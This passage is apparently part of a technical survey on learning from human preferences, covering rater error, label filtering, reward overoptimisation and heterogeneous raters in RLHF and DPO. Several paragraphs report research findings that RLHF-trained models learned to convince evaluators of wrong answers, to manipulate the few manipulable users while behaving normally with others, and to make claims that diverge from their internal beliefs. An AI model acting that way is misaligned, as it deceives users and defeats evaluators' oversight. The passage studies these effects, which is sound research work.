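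They accept that human preferences are often circular, especially for near ties, subjective questions and groups of raters with different tastes. They don't try to represent the cycles. Instead, they treat conflicting labels as a sign of unreliable data, put more labelling effort into those areas, and drop or reverse labels that contradict their reward models. As evidence that this resolves conflicts, they report that their combined method agreed with human judgment on 93% of objective comparisons and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without it. These rates don't measure cycles, so they can't show how many cycles the filter removed or whether those cycles were mistakes.

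The filter would also remove genuine cycles. A reward model trained on X, Y and Z ranks them X, Z, Y. Filtering by that order throws out or reverses the labels for Y over Z and Z over X, although 60% of raters hold each of those preferences. The remaining labels then fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so a good fit to filtered data is no evidence that the raters followed it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss minority preferences.

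### Whether raters get better or worse

Cheng and colleagues' strongest result for RoSMID assumes that raters' errors shrink as they gain experience. This can't happen in a fixed dataset, where the comparisons have already been made. A developer who keeps collecting comparisons during training might see raters improve, though Liu and colleagues' results suggest that tools and clear criteria also matter a great deal. As the model improves, however, its answers become more alike and its mistakes harder to spot.

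Training can make this worse by rewarding mistakes that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. Nobody had trained the model to deceive, but a convincing wrong answer earned the same reward as a right one. People with more time or better tools might have caught more of the errors.

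Later work found similar effects in other settings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and behave normally with the rest, so an average over all users would barely show the manipulation. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that RLHF weakened the link between the claims models made to users and the probabilities they internally assigned to those claims.

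An error rate that rises during training violates both the assumption that errors shrink and the requirement that C grow more slowly than T. Suppose the share of wrong answers climbs steadily from 1% to 5% over a million comparisons. That makes 30,000 wrong answers in total, or 30 times √T. Most of them come late, when errors harm RoSMID most.

A reward model's mistakes can matter more as the language model drifts from its starting point, even if raters judge no more answers. Aouad and colleagues build on a 2023 finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that, as a model drifts, true quality first rises and then stalls or falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. The further the model drifts, the more answers it finds that the reward model overrates. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the drift limit D grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A developer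 with a hundred times as many relevant comparisons could raise D by about 4.6.

### Raters who differ and stay anonymous

Some of what looks like error comes from raters who want different things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) divides raters into types, each with its own scores and its own Bradley–Terry model. The developer wants one language model that does well by the average of the types' scores. The paper proves that labels that don't identify the raters aren't enough to learn even the ranking by this average.

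A two-answer example shows why. In one population, everyone scores A above B by 0.21, so A wins 55% of comparisons. In another, three quarters of the raters score A above B by 1, and the remaining quarter score B above A by 4. A again wins 55%, but B has the higher average score. The developer can't distinguish these two populations from anonymous labels, however many it collects.

Repeated labels from the same person can distinguish the two populations. If the developer asks each rater the same question twice and the answers are independent, raters pick A both times in 31% of cases in the first population and 40% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much raters differ, and add a correction for these differences to DPO. The corrected method improves on ordinary DPO but is still an approximation.

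Like reward modelling, ordinary DPO ranks answers by Borda score when raters differ, so it can favour an answer that few people like much. In one example, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average score, but DPO ranks it first because it wins 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others. Researchers also estimated scores from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys and found that showing some options more often could change the Borda order for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

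With more information, a method can be consistent, meaning it finds the right model given enough data. Suppose the developer knows every type and gets a label from each one on every pair. Among the pairs on which all types agree, the odds of one answer winning depend only on the sum of the types' score gaps, which is what the developer needs. In the summary example, all three types pick the long summary over the medium one 6.9% of the time and the medium over the long 2.5%. The long summary therefore wins 73% of the unanimous cases and is correctly ranked above the medium one.

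However, 91% of the comparisons in this example go unused because the types disagree on them. At three labels per attempt, each usable comparison takes about 32 labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no such direct loss can use the disagreements and still be consistent. A developer can avoid discarding these comparisons by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores and relabelling the data with the result, but this requires knowing who belongs to which type and storing a model for each.

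The researchers tested the unanimous-only loss on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The model's ranking agreed with the raters' true average preference in 71.7% of test cases, against 67.4% for ordinary DPO on anonymous labels. For reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%. The researchers drew new labels from the simulated raters until all three types agreed, which is easy in a simulation but would be expensive with people.

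Averaging the types' scores is a choice. Shirali and colleagues show that a plain or weighted average is the only way to combine the scores that gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the comparisons. Other goals, such as doing best by the worst-off type, would depend on details of the scores that can't be learned from comparisons. They add that a policymaker may still want to give some groups more weight. In the population where a quarter is strongly opposed, a plain average lets that quarter outweigh the majority, while a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel.
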